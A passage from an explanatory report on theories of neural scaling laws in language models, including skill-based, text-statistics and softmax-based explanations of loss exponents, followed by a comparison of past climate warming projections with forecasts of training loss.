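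Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, add that the power-law part of the spectrum extends only as far as the number of features or the number of training examples, whichever is smaller. Increasing either number therefore stops helping once it exceeds the other. The Chinchilla formula, which has separate terms for parameters and tokens, behaves the same way.

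The dimension of the data can explain why the spectrum follows a power law. Smooth patterns on a d-dimensional surface can be built from waves, and the number of waves up to a frequency f grows as f^d. The nth wave, in order of frequency, therefore has a frequency proportional to n^(1/d). If the strength of a wave falls as a power of its frequency, it also falls as a power of n, in the form n^-(1+α), where α is proportional to 1/d. Bahri and colleagues use this argument to connect the two theories.

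The main weakness of spectrum theories is that they assume fixed features. A language model learns features, such as representations of grammar and meaning, during training, and Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that fixed-feature theories offer limited guidance about such models. Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale better than random ones even for images. A researcher could measure the spectrum of a language model's trained features, but only after training the model whose loss the theory was supposed to predict.

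### Skills that a network either has or lacks

Hutter derived small exponents from a much simpler learner, one that only memorises. Each example is an item with a label, and the learner makes an error whenever it meets an item for the first time. If item i makes up a fraction θᵢ of the data, the expected error after n examples is

error(n) = Σ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Each term is the probability that the next item is i and that i has not appeared before. The shape of the curve depends on how the frequencies are distributed. With m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially from one item to the next, the error falls as 1/n. The exponent is smaller than 1 only when the frequencies fall as a power law, i^(−(1+α)), which gives an exponent of α/(1+α). In this model, a small exponent comes from a long tail of rare items. *Learning curves in natural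 and artificial systems* (2026) describes the same contrast between equal and power-law frequencies for the share of situations that a learner has not mastered.

Memorising is a poor description of what language models do. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace the items with skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be recalling a fact or doing a step of arithmetic. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that networks learn the most used skills first, and that the kth most used skill is needed for a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(1+α)).

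A network that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. By the same integral as before, the total frequency of those others is proportional to n^(−α). To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues ask how many skills a given number of parameters or examples can provide:

- If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).
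- If the network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it, the last skill it learns is the one that appears τ times in D examples. Its frequency is τ/D, so n^(−(1+α)) ∝ τ/D and n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)). The reducible loss then falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

Data has a smaller exponent than parameters because each new skill is rarer than the last. With α = 0.5, ten times the parameters gives ten times as many skills and leaves 32 percent of the reducible loss. Ten times the data gives only 4.6 times as many skills and leaves 46 percent.

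Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks mostly learned common subtasks before rare ones, and learned each one quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. If language works the same way, a language model could gain particular abilities abruptly while its loss falls steadily.

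The results for language models were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it dropped at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any gradual improvement can be described as a series of small jumps. They also grouped tokens by skill automatically and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies were roughly consistent with Pythia's exponent of 0.083. That exponent came from the six smaller models, since the largest one did not fit the trend.

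One prediction can be checked without identifying any skills. If the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent should be α/(1+α), which is always smaller than α. Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.071, but the measured value was 0.095. The prediction is fairly close for the original Chinchilla fit (0.25, against a fitted value of 0.28) and further off for the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (0.26, against 0.37). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, and proposes an alternative in which the exponents for steps and parameters are equal.

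The theory also assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law. Skills can't simply be words, because the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. That would make α close to zero, and larger models would hardly improve. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) tries to derive the power law by treating data as points that connect at random into clusters. Under some conditions, the cluster sizes follow a power law and each cluster acts like a skill, with networks learning many skills gradually and in parallel. Under other conditions, one large cluster dominates and the dimension theory applies.

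Skills in these models are also independent of one another, whereas language combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's learner with networks trained on an artificial language with this layered structure, whose error follows an S-shaped curve. A theory of language models probably has to take into account the order of tokens as well as their frequencies.

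### From word frequencies to a limit on scaling

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) connects word frequencies to scaling through entropy. It starts from Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the kth most common word falls as k^(−1/b), with b between 0 and 1. The number of different words in a text of t tokens then grows as t^b (Heaps' law). If new words bring information that the earlier text could not have supplied, the entropy of the text contains a part that also grows as t^b (Hilberg's hypothesis). Per token, this part shrinks as t^(−(1−b)), and no model trained on t tokens can reduce its loss faster. The data exponent is therefore at most 1 − b, and a similar argument limits the parameter exponent to at most (1 − b)/b.

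Estimates made with text compression programs put b at about 0.8, which puts the limits at 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan's exponents are well below these limits, but both Chinchilla fits exceed them. Dębowski cautions that the estimate of b comes from corpora of a different size than those used to fit scaling laws, and that a parameter count is an imperfect measure of how much information a model can hold. One step of his derivation also treats text as a series of references to independent facts, an assumption he calls highly idealised. He doesn't claim to predict the exact exponents.

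### An exponent predicted from two statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues also start from how entropy falls as context grows, but they add a second statistic that lets them predict the exponent rather than only bound it. They ask how much preceding text a model can use after training on P tokens.

Suppose "umbrella" makes "rain" more likely ten tokens later. A model can learn this association only if it stands out from chance in the training text. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, Cagnetta and colleagues counted how often one follows the other at a distance of n tokens, and subtracted the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. The strength of the leading pattern in the resulting table falls with distance as n^(−β). (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla formula.) Chance fluctuations in P tokens have a size of about 1/√P. The usable context n* ends where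 the two are equal:

(n*)^(−β) ∝ P^(−1/2), which gives n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The other statistic is the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens. It falls towards a final value H∞ as n^(−γ). A model that makes good use of the context available to it will have a loss close to the entropy at n*, so

L(P) − H∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

On this account, more data helps mainly because it lets the model use words from further back. The exponent 1 − b, which limits scaling in Dębowski's argument, corresponds to γ. Dividing γ by 2β accounts for how slowly the usable context grows.

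Cagnetta and colleagues measured both statistics in TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style models on different amounts of each collection, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. The fitted exponents in the table come from the first eight points of each learning curve, and the last two rows are calculated from the formulas.

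| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted exponent (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Usable context after tenfold data | 3.7 times as long | 3.4 times as long |
| Reducible loss left after tenfold data | 65% | 72% |

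Ten times as much data thus cuts the reducible loss by 35 percent on TinyStories and 28 percent on WikiText. Halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much data on TinyStories and about 140 times as much on WikiText. The uncertainty grows with the length of the extrapolation. Within the error range for WikiText, ten times as much data leaves between 68 and 77 percent of the reducible loss, and a thousand times as much leaves between 32 and 45 percent.

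The predictions agree with the fitted exponents for both corpora, but for TinyStories the agreement weakens as the fit includes larger datasets. The predicted range for TinyStories is 0.172 to 0.198. Fitting the first five points gives an interval of 0.177 to 0.195, which lies within that range, while fitting twelve gives 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps it. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the usable context approaches the longest context a model can read, which may explain part of the change. With eight points each, the fitted intervals for the two corpora do not overlap, which is some evidence against the claim that exponents do not depend on the data.

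Comparing whole learning curves is a more demanding test, because a coincidence in one exponent would not make them match the theory. Cagnetta and colleagues plotted the loss separately for predictions made from n previous tokens, with n equal to one, two, three and so on. Predictions from longer contexts need more data before they improve, so the curves are spread out. The theory implies that dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should bring them all onto a single curve. On both corpora the rescaled curves approximately matched, and the match became visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its measured range.

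LLaMA-type models trained on TinyStories were the one exception. Their curves matched best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the models' loss still followed the predicted 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this.

The derivation also assumes that models quickly learn to use nearby tokens. If they didn't, the slow improvement within the usable context would determine the exponent instead. For contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories, the loss did fall faster than the predicted overall rate, as the assumption requires. The assumption probably fails for kernel models and shallow networks, which struggle to learn even simple artificial grammars. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention that other types of network might improve faster than their formula predicts, as convolutional networks do on certain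 artificial languages.

The formula is less certain to apply to large commercial models. In these experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Developers now train models on trillions of tokens, and those models can read contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In WikiText, correlations also follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues used the short-distance value of β. By their formula, the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts, so an exponent measured on small runs would be wrong for large runs.

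The estimate of γ relies on the losses of trained models. It is weakest for WikiText, where only the first three points of the entropy curve had settled enough to use. Different types of model gave consistent values, which supports the view that γ is a property of the text. If so, researchers could estimate γ from one well-trained model and use it for other architectures, avoiding many of the training runs that a conventional fit needs.

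The formula gives the exponent but not the coefficient or H∞, and it applies only when the model is large enough and trained for long enough that data is the only limit. Even if the exponent is correct, a developer deciding how to divide a budget between parameters and tokens would still have to fit the rest of the scaling law to training runs.

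## Theories that trace scaling laws to the network and its training

Experiments have found that a network can follow a scaling law even when its training data contains no power laws. Most theories that start from the data do not cover this case, because they explain the power law in the loss by another power law, for example in how often a network needs each skill or in how quickly the correlation between words weakens with distance. Some researchers conclude from these experiments that the exponents come from the network's design and the way it learns, and would be much the same for almost any text.

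### Scaling laws for random walks

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) replaced text with random walks on a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Each step of a walk follows a randomly chosen link from the current node, and the sequence of visited nodes serves as a text in which every node is a token. Their main graph had about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 randomly placed links. All nodes in such a graph have a similar number of links, so no token is very common or very rare. Token frequencies therefore don't follow a power law, and neither does the influence of one step on later steps, which decays exponentially.

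They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next node. The loss still fell towards its floor as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted much worse, with an average squared error more than 6 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

To predict these walks, a network only has to learn the probability of each possible step. A program that counted the steps in its training data would have the classical data exponent of 1. The transformers improved more slowly, so the statistics of the walk can't be the only thing that sets their exponent.

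A scaling law therefore does not require a power law in the data. It is unclear whether language models work the same way, since their data exponents are only about half as large or less. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that power laws might develop inside the network during training even when the data has none, in which case a version of the spectrum theories could still hold. Their results for random graphs depended on careful tuning. They point out that perfect tuning at every size might even remove the power law in parameters, because small networks can often represent a good solution but fail to learn it.

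The same researchers then simplified language in stages. They made the simplest text by drawing each token based only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from pairs of neighbouring tokens in web text. They also generated text with one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on web text. The table gives the results for new two-layer transformers trained on each kind of text. Each exponent is an average over several fits, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.13.

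| Training text | Estimated irreducible loss | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from token pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The parameter exponent halves between the simplest text and real text, even when the vocabulary, context length and batch size stay the same. These experiments pose problems for both families of theory, because scaling laws can arise without power laws in the data, but the exponent can still depend on the data.

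### Why confident predictions are slow to learn

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bring together three mechanisms that would fix the exponents for almost any text. One concerns training length, one network width and one network depth.

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, y. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

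pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ)

A model can be nearly certain of one token only if that token's score is far above the others. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast training produces such gaps. It uses a "student" network that consists of only the last layer, which produces the scores, and learns to copy a fixed "teacher" of the same kind. The student's scores have a typical spread s. The teacher's spread is much larger, so the teacher is almost certain of a single token.

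Most of the student's remaining loss comes from inputs on which the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores. As s grows, the share of these close calls shrinks in proportion to 1/s, and the loss shrinks with it. Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s². So

L ∝ 1/s

ds/dt ∝ 1/s², which gives s³ ∝ t and s ∝ t^(1/3)

L ∝ t^(−1/3)

Eight times as much training therefore halves this part of the loss. The argument assumes only one thing about the text, that the next token is usually fairly predictable. Other properties of the data change the coefficient but not the exponent.

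The loss follows the power law only in the middle of training. It falls roughly exponentially early on, while the student's predictions are still nearly uniform, and exponentially again once the student is close to the teacher. Knowing these limits would help a forecaster, but they are hard to apply to a real model. Liu and colleagues, treating the scores as independent and normally distributed, estimate that the power law should begin at a spread of about 4.6. Matching the irreducible loss in the original Chinchilla fit takes a spread of at least 6.9. That could be a narrow window, since their calculations gave clear power laws when the teacher's spread was 100. The estimate is rough because scores in real models are not independent, so the case for language models depends mainly on measured loss curves.

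The researchers took those curves from Pythia, whose developers published copies of each model from many points in training. They measured time as the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, because a step with a higher learning rate moves the parameters further. After early training, the reducible loss fell with an exponent close to 1/3, and the curves for models of different sizes nearly coincided once the researchers subtracted each model's final loss. OLMo, another open model family, behaved similarly.

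Contrary to the derivation, Pythia's loss keeps falling at the same rate after the spread of the scores stops growing partway through training. Liu and colleagues attribute this later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights rather than their size. They saw the same behaviour in their student network, but acknowledge that their solvable case cannot explain why the later improvement also has an exponent of 1/3.

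### Width and overlapping features

In a language model, each token's state is a list of m numbers, where m is the width of the network. Researchers think of a feature, such as "this word is a verb", as a direction in the space of these numbers. Only m directions in this space can be at right angles to one another, and language has many more features than that. A network can represent more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition, but then each feature interferes slightly with the others.

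Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use geometry to explain the effect of width. In a network of width m, the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. If interference from this overlap causes the error, the loss should also fall as 1/m.

This holds when superposition is strong, meaning that the network represents all features and lets them overlap. When superposition is weak, the network represents only the most frequent features cleanly and leaves out the rest. The loss then depends on how often the missing features occur, much as in the discrete-skill theory of Michaud and colleagues, so the data sets the exponent. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they analysed, so their theory implies that the data does not set the exponent for current models.

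### Depth and averaging

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the token's state. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways a network could use its layers. Layers could build on one another, with early ones handling grammar and later ones meaning. They could move the state along a smooth path in small steps, so that more layers follow the path more accurately. Or they could all make roughly the same correction with different errors, which average out when the updates are added. The average of ℓ independent errors has a typical squared size proportional to 1/ℓ, so in this third case the loss would fall as 1/depth.

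In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the hidden state by similar small amounts for 99.6 percent of tokens. In deeper models each update was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Both findings are evidence against the idea that most layers add new levels of abstraction. Successive updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which is hard to reconcile with the hidden state following a smooth path through the layers.

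The depth exponent is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems. In small test networks that had to follow a smooth path, the exponent was also close to 1 early in training and only later reached 3. A measured exponent near 1 could therefore mean that the layers average out errors, or that they follow a smooth path and need more training. It is also unclear why layers would behave alike, which *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) describes as unexplained by the earlier work. The paper also notes that a theory of simplified, linear transformers links the depth exponent to a power law in the data after all.

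### Deriving one-third and one-sixth

Adding the three parts to the irreducible loss L₀ gives

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Liu and Gore replace training time with the number of training tokens, D. The two grow roughly together in a single pass over fresh text if the developer keeps the learning rate and batch size suitably matched.

A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, the depth is ℓ = N/(12m²), and the part of the loss that depends on the network's shape becomes

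c_m/m + 12·c_ℓ·m²/N

This sum is lowest where m³ = c_m·N/(24·c_ℓ). The best width and depth therefore both grow as N^(1/3), and both terms fall as N^(−1/3), which is the one-third law for model size. With eight times the parameters, the best width and depth double, and each term halves.

The law for compute follows from C = 6ND. The loss above the floor is now c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3). This is the Chinchilla formula with equal exponents, so the best N and D each grow as C^(1/2). Each term then falls as (C^(1/2))^(−1/3), or

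L − L₀ ∝ C^(−1/6)

Ten times the compute leaves 68 percent of the reducible loss, and halving it takes 64 times the compute.

### Fits to existing runs

Liu and Gore fitted these formulas to Pythia, to the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues extracted from the Chinchilla paper, and to Farseer, a set of 404 runs by another team. They held the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted only the coefficients and L₀. As a check, they also let the exponents vary:

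| Runs | Quantity | Theoretical exponent | Freely fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Tokens | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Tokens | 0.33 | 0.35 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The values are close to the theory's predictions, though the width exponent for Chinchilla is about two standard errors away and the parameter exponent for Farseer about three. Pythia provides little evidence about width and depth, because the researchers fitted three numbers to only six final losses.

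Choices in the fitting also matter. Liu and Gore left out 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the Farseer runs because they judged that these models had trained too little for the law to apply. They held the exponents fixed and chose the number of runs to drop that gave the smallest uncertainty in the coefficients. Runs that disagree with the formula increase that uncertainty, so this procedure tends to remove them. The depth study's fit to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs gave a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01 instead of 0.34 ± 0.01. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size and got data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41, so the true uncertainty is clearly larger than 0.01.

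All of these are fits to runs that already existed. A stricter test would be to fit the coefficients to small runs and publish a forecast for a much larger run before training it. Fixing the exponents would make such a forecast more definite, because a fit in N and D would then have three unknowns instead of five. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Liu and Gore's coefficients for Chinchilla give a loss of 2.53, the same as the earlier fits. For 7 trillion parameters and 140 trillion tokens, they give 1.80, halfway between the original Chinchilla formula's 1.75 and the refit's 1.85.

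Even when the exponents are known, small errors in the coefficients can substantially change the estimate of the best number of tokens per parameter. The formula for this number is (c_D/c_N)³, so a 10 percent error in the ratio changes it by about a third. Liu and Gore get 36 tokens per parameter from the Chinchilla runs when they fit width and depth separately, but their coefficients from a fit to total parameters imply about 24.

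### Do the exponents depend on the text?

Cagnetta and colleagues predicted a data exponent of 0.185 for children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia. According to Liu and Gore, the exponent should be 1/3 for both datasets in a large, well-trained model, and only the coefficients should differ. Ten times the data would leave 65 percent of the reducible loss for the stories and 72 percent for Wikipedia under Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents, compared with 46 percent for both under Liu and Gore's.

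The published exponents for large language models favour one-third, at least for data. The Chinchilla fits gave 0.28 and 0.37. Kaplan's much lower value of 0.095 came from a formula without an irreducible loss, and omitting that term can badly distort an exponent. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses that Michaud and colleagues had used, leaving out the irreducible loss nearly halved the exponent for parameters.

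The two theories might describe different conditions. In the softmax study, Liu and colleagues distinguish between research on the best loss attainable from a limited dataset, with as much training as needed, and research on a single pass over fresh text. In a single pass, more data also means more training, so a model's loss might fall mainly because it has trained for longer. Liu and Gore suggest that the theories could also apply to different stages of training. The statistics of the text would set the exponent early on, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the one-third law would hold later.

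Neither division removes the conflict entirely. A single pass over D tokens can't reach a lower loss than the best possible training on those tokens. If that best loss falls with an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, the loss from a single pass can't keep falling with an exponent of 0.33. Either the one-third law holds only over a limited range, or the exponent for limited data rises at larger scales. The second is possible, since Cagnetta and colleagues found that correlations in Wikipedia follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens.

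Researchers could test the theories against each other by training the same type of network on several corpora with widely different statistics, preferably artificial ones they can adjust. For each corpus, one set of models would read fresh text once, and another would train on a limited amount of text until it stopped improving. If the exponents for fresh text differed between corpora as the statistics predict, the fixed-exponent hypothesis would fail. If they were all near 1/3 while the exponents for limited text varied, each theory would be right under its own conditions. Researchers could also keep the text the same and replace the softmax. Liu and colleagues expect that a network could follow a different law if it did not have to spread its probabilities over the whole vocabulary, whereas a theory based only on the text predicts no change.

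Barkeshli and colleagues' experiment with simplified language comes closest so far. Its parameter exponents varied too much to fit a strict version of the fixed-exponent hypothesis. Defenders of the hypothesis could answer that text drawn from token pairs is too unpredictable for the softmax argument to apply, and that two-layer transformers are too small to settle the question.

Whether the amount of text or the number of training steps limits how far the loss falls matters to developers who are running out of new text. If the amount of text is the limit, training on the same text again should help little. Liu and Gore argue that the number of steps may be the limit instead, in which case further passes over a large and varied dataset could keep lowering the loss.

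### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Theory has been more useful for choosing training settings than for predicting exponents. Every point on a scaling law should come from a well-tuned model, and tuning takes many training runs. In their work on random walks, Barkeshli and colleagues tried 14 learning rates and trained three copies of the model for each combination of settings. No developer can do this with a model that takes months to train. A learning rate tuned on a small model can also be wrong for a large one, because with the usual set-up the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider.

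Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, solves much of this problem. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it by asking what happens as the width of a network goes to infinity. They wrote each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, for example

learning rate = η₀ · width^c

and worked out which values of c keep training stable. Simon and colleagues explain that the useful choices lead to one of two outcomes. In one, the network's internal features hardly change during training. In the other, which μP selects, they keep changing by a substantial amount however wide the network is. The best η₀ is then nearly the same for narrow and wide networks, so developers can find it on small models and reuse it on large ones.

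μP makes forecasts more reliable, though it doesn't predict an exponent. It reduces the risk that a large run falls short of the curve because it was tuned less well than the small runs. The theory behind μP is still incomplete, because it describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the settings carry over so well between the much narrower networks people train.

μP may also affect the exponents themselves. Barkeshli and colleagues found a parameter exponent of about 0.5 with μP and 0.35 with the standard set-up. They call this preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size. If the result holds in larger models, it would be awkward for the fixed-exponent hypothesis, since μP changes how a network trains but not the text or the softmax.

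### No exponent predicted in advance across settings

Simon and colleagues treat calculating exponents in advance as the decisive test for a theory of scaling. They conclude that no framework can yet do this robustly across realistic settings, though they count the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. They also remark that the measured exponents don't look like simple fractions, which conflicts with Liu and Gore's value of one-third. Published estimates of the data exponent from the Chinchilla runs alone range from 0.28 to 0.41, which is too wide a range to settle the disagreement.

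Cagnetta and colleagues calculated exponents from the text, but tested them only on small corpora and short contexts. Liu and colleagues derived an exponent consistent with much larger models, but the Chinchilla values on either side of it had already been public for years. In both theories, the irreducible loss must still be fitted to data.

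## How past forecasts of warming and of training runs turned out

Projections of global warming published since 1970 missed the later trend by about 30 percent on average, while the best-documented forecasts of training loss were off by 1 percent or less. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because climate scientists measure the error against the change in temperature, while AI developers measure it against the whole loss, most of which no model could ever remove. On a common scale the gap is smaller, but the loss forecasts are still more accurate.

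### Seventeen projections of warming

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) collected 17 projections, the latest from 2001. These were projections from 1970 to the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and future CO2, plus the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. They also examined the IPCC's 2007 projection but left it out of the main count because ten years of temperatures were too few to judge it.

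Hausfather's team compared each projection only with temperatures measured after its publication, up to 2017 or the end of the projection. This avoids the problem with tuning, since nobody could have adjusted a model to match those temperatures. The team called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this test, four showed too much warming, and three showed too little.

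This test is lenient towards short projections, because natural variation makes a short trend uncertain. The researchers therefore also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projected trend) / (error of a forecast of no change)

A perfect projection scores 1, and a forecast of no change, which misses all of the observed warming, scores 0. The average skill of 0.69 therefore corresponds to an error of about 31 percent of the observed warming. The IPCC's 2001 projection scored 0.81, but its uncertainty range ran from 0.15 to 0.98, so its pass is weak evidence that it was accurate.

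In the early 1970s, a forecast of no change in temperature was a serious alternative to a forecast of warming, because scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades. By the 1990s, the no-change forecast was much easier to outperform.

### Correcting for the wrong forcing

A projection can go wrong because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the change in forcing and scaled the result to a doubling of CO2:

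implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

Suppose a model warms by 0.6 K while its assumed forcing rises by 1.2 watts per square metre. Its implied response is 1.85 K. If the real forcing rises by only 1.0 and the world warms by 0.5 K, the real response is also 1.85 K. The projection was 20 percent too warm, but the model responded correctly to the forcing it was given. (The figure is lower than the climate sensitivity because the ocean is still taking up heat.)

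By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Eight of the 17 used forcing that was clearly stronger or weaker than the best estimates of actual forcing.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, a co-author, defends the correction in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). Even a model with perfect physics would have missed if its makers had assumed 450 parts per million of CO2 in 2020, as some did. The correction also exposes projections that were right by accident:

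| Projection | Skill, temperature trend | Skill after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

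Mitchell's temperatures were nearly right because his model responded too strongly to a forcing that was too weak. Several other projections from the 1970s had the same two errors. They assumed that the ocean does not delay surface warming, and they left out every influence except CO2. Rasool and Schneider's model failed on both measures. Schmidt attributes this mainly to the model leaving out how the stratosphere adjusts to added CO2 and how water vapour absorbs sunlight. Schneider identified the problem in 1975, and his new calculation with Thompson, in 1981, scored 0.76 before the correction and 0.82 after it.

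The correction raised the number of passes from ten to 14 of the 17 projections, but it improved the skill of eight and lowered that of eight others. Part of the rise in passes probably comes from wider margins of error. The real forcing is uncertain, so a model's response can differ considerably from the central estimate and still pass.

The correction is fair when testing climate physics. But the uncorrected score is the relevant one for a government that used one of these projections to plan for 2017, because it needed the right temperature. Neither score tests much of the detail in a modern climate model. George Tselioudis observed in a comment on Schmidt's post that greenhouse gases have dominated the global trend so thoroughly that even 1970s models, with no real ocean circulation and only rudimentary clouds, captured it.

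### Hansen's 1988 projection

James Hansen of NASA presented a warming projection with three scenarios to the US Senate in 1988, and critics have cited it as a failure ever since. Emissions grew fast in Scenario A, and drastic cuts limited them in Scenario C. Hansen and his colleagues called Scenario B, which fell between the two, "perhaps the most plausible".

From 1988 to 2017, Hansen's Scenario B projected about 54 percent more warming than was observed. Its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the central estimate of actual forcing, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons than actually occurred. Halocarbons are a group of gases that includes the CFCs once used in refrigerators. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21 percent too much for each unit of forcing. The overestimated forcing therefore explains more than half of the error.

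A mismatch in the data may explain some of the remaining 21 percent gap. Model trends use air temperature everywhere, while the observed records use water temperature over the oceans, which warms more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this makes model trends look about 7 percent too high. Allowing for it would cut the gap to about 13 percent, well within the uncertainty.

Scenario C comes from the same model but fails after the correction. Its forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, while the surface keeps warming because the ocean is still responding to earlier forcing. Dividing the warming by a forcing that has stopped growing makes the response look too strong. Scenarios A and B use identical physics and pass, so the fault lies in the correction, which assumes that warming rises in proportion to forcing.

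Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has often criticised climate scientists' use of forecasts, wrote in 2008 that observed temperatures lay outside all three of Hansen's scenarios. He also called it laughable to claim that Hansen's projection and the IPCC's later ones were all right, because they were inconsistent with one another. Under Schmidt's post he repeated that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". Another commenter replied that observed warming had fallen between Scenarios B and C, which matches the data to 2017. Pielke is right that Scenario B overshot as a forecast of temperature. His charge of inconsistency is weaker, since projections with different forcing should give different temperatures even with the same physics.

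### The record-warm years after 2017

The comparison by Hausfather and colleagues ends before the record-warm years 2023 and 2024. Some climate scientists see those years as evidence that warming has accelerated, while others think natural variation could still explain them. A steeper observed trend would reduce the apparent error of projections that were too warm, such as Scenario B, and increase the error of those that were too cool.

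The length of the record matters a great deal in this dispute, because a few warm years at the end can look like a sharp acceleration in a short record but make little difference to the trend in a long one. Suppose the last two years of a record each lie 0.2 K above a straight trend. In a record from 1988 to 2025, they raise the fitted trend by about 0.016 K per decade, which would hardly alter the score of an old projection. In a record from 2011 to 2025, they raise it by about 0.09 K per decade.

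If warming has accelerated, the cause determines whether the models were wrong. A projection that assumed too many aerosols would have the wrong forcing but could still have the right physics. The models would have a feedback wrong if clouds respond more strongly to warming than expected. Skeie's result for 2023 and 2024 is evidence against a large feedback error, though two years can't rule one out. The hot models of the latest generation are also too new for a comparison of this length.

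### Forecasts of training loss

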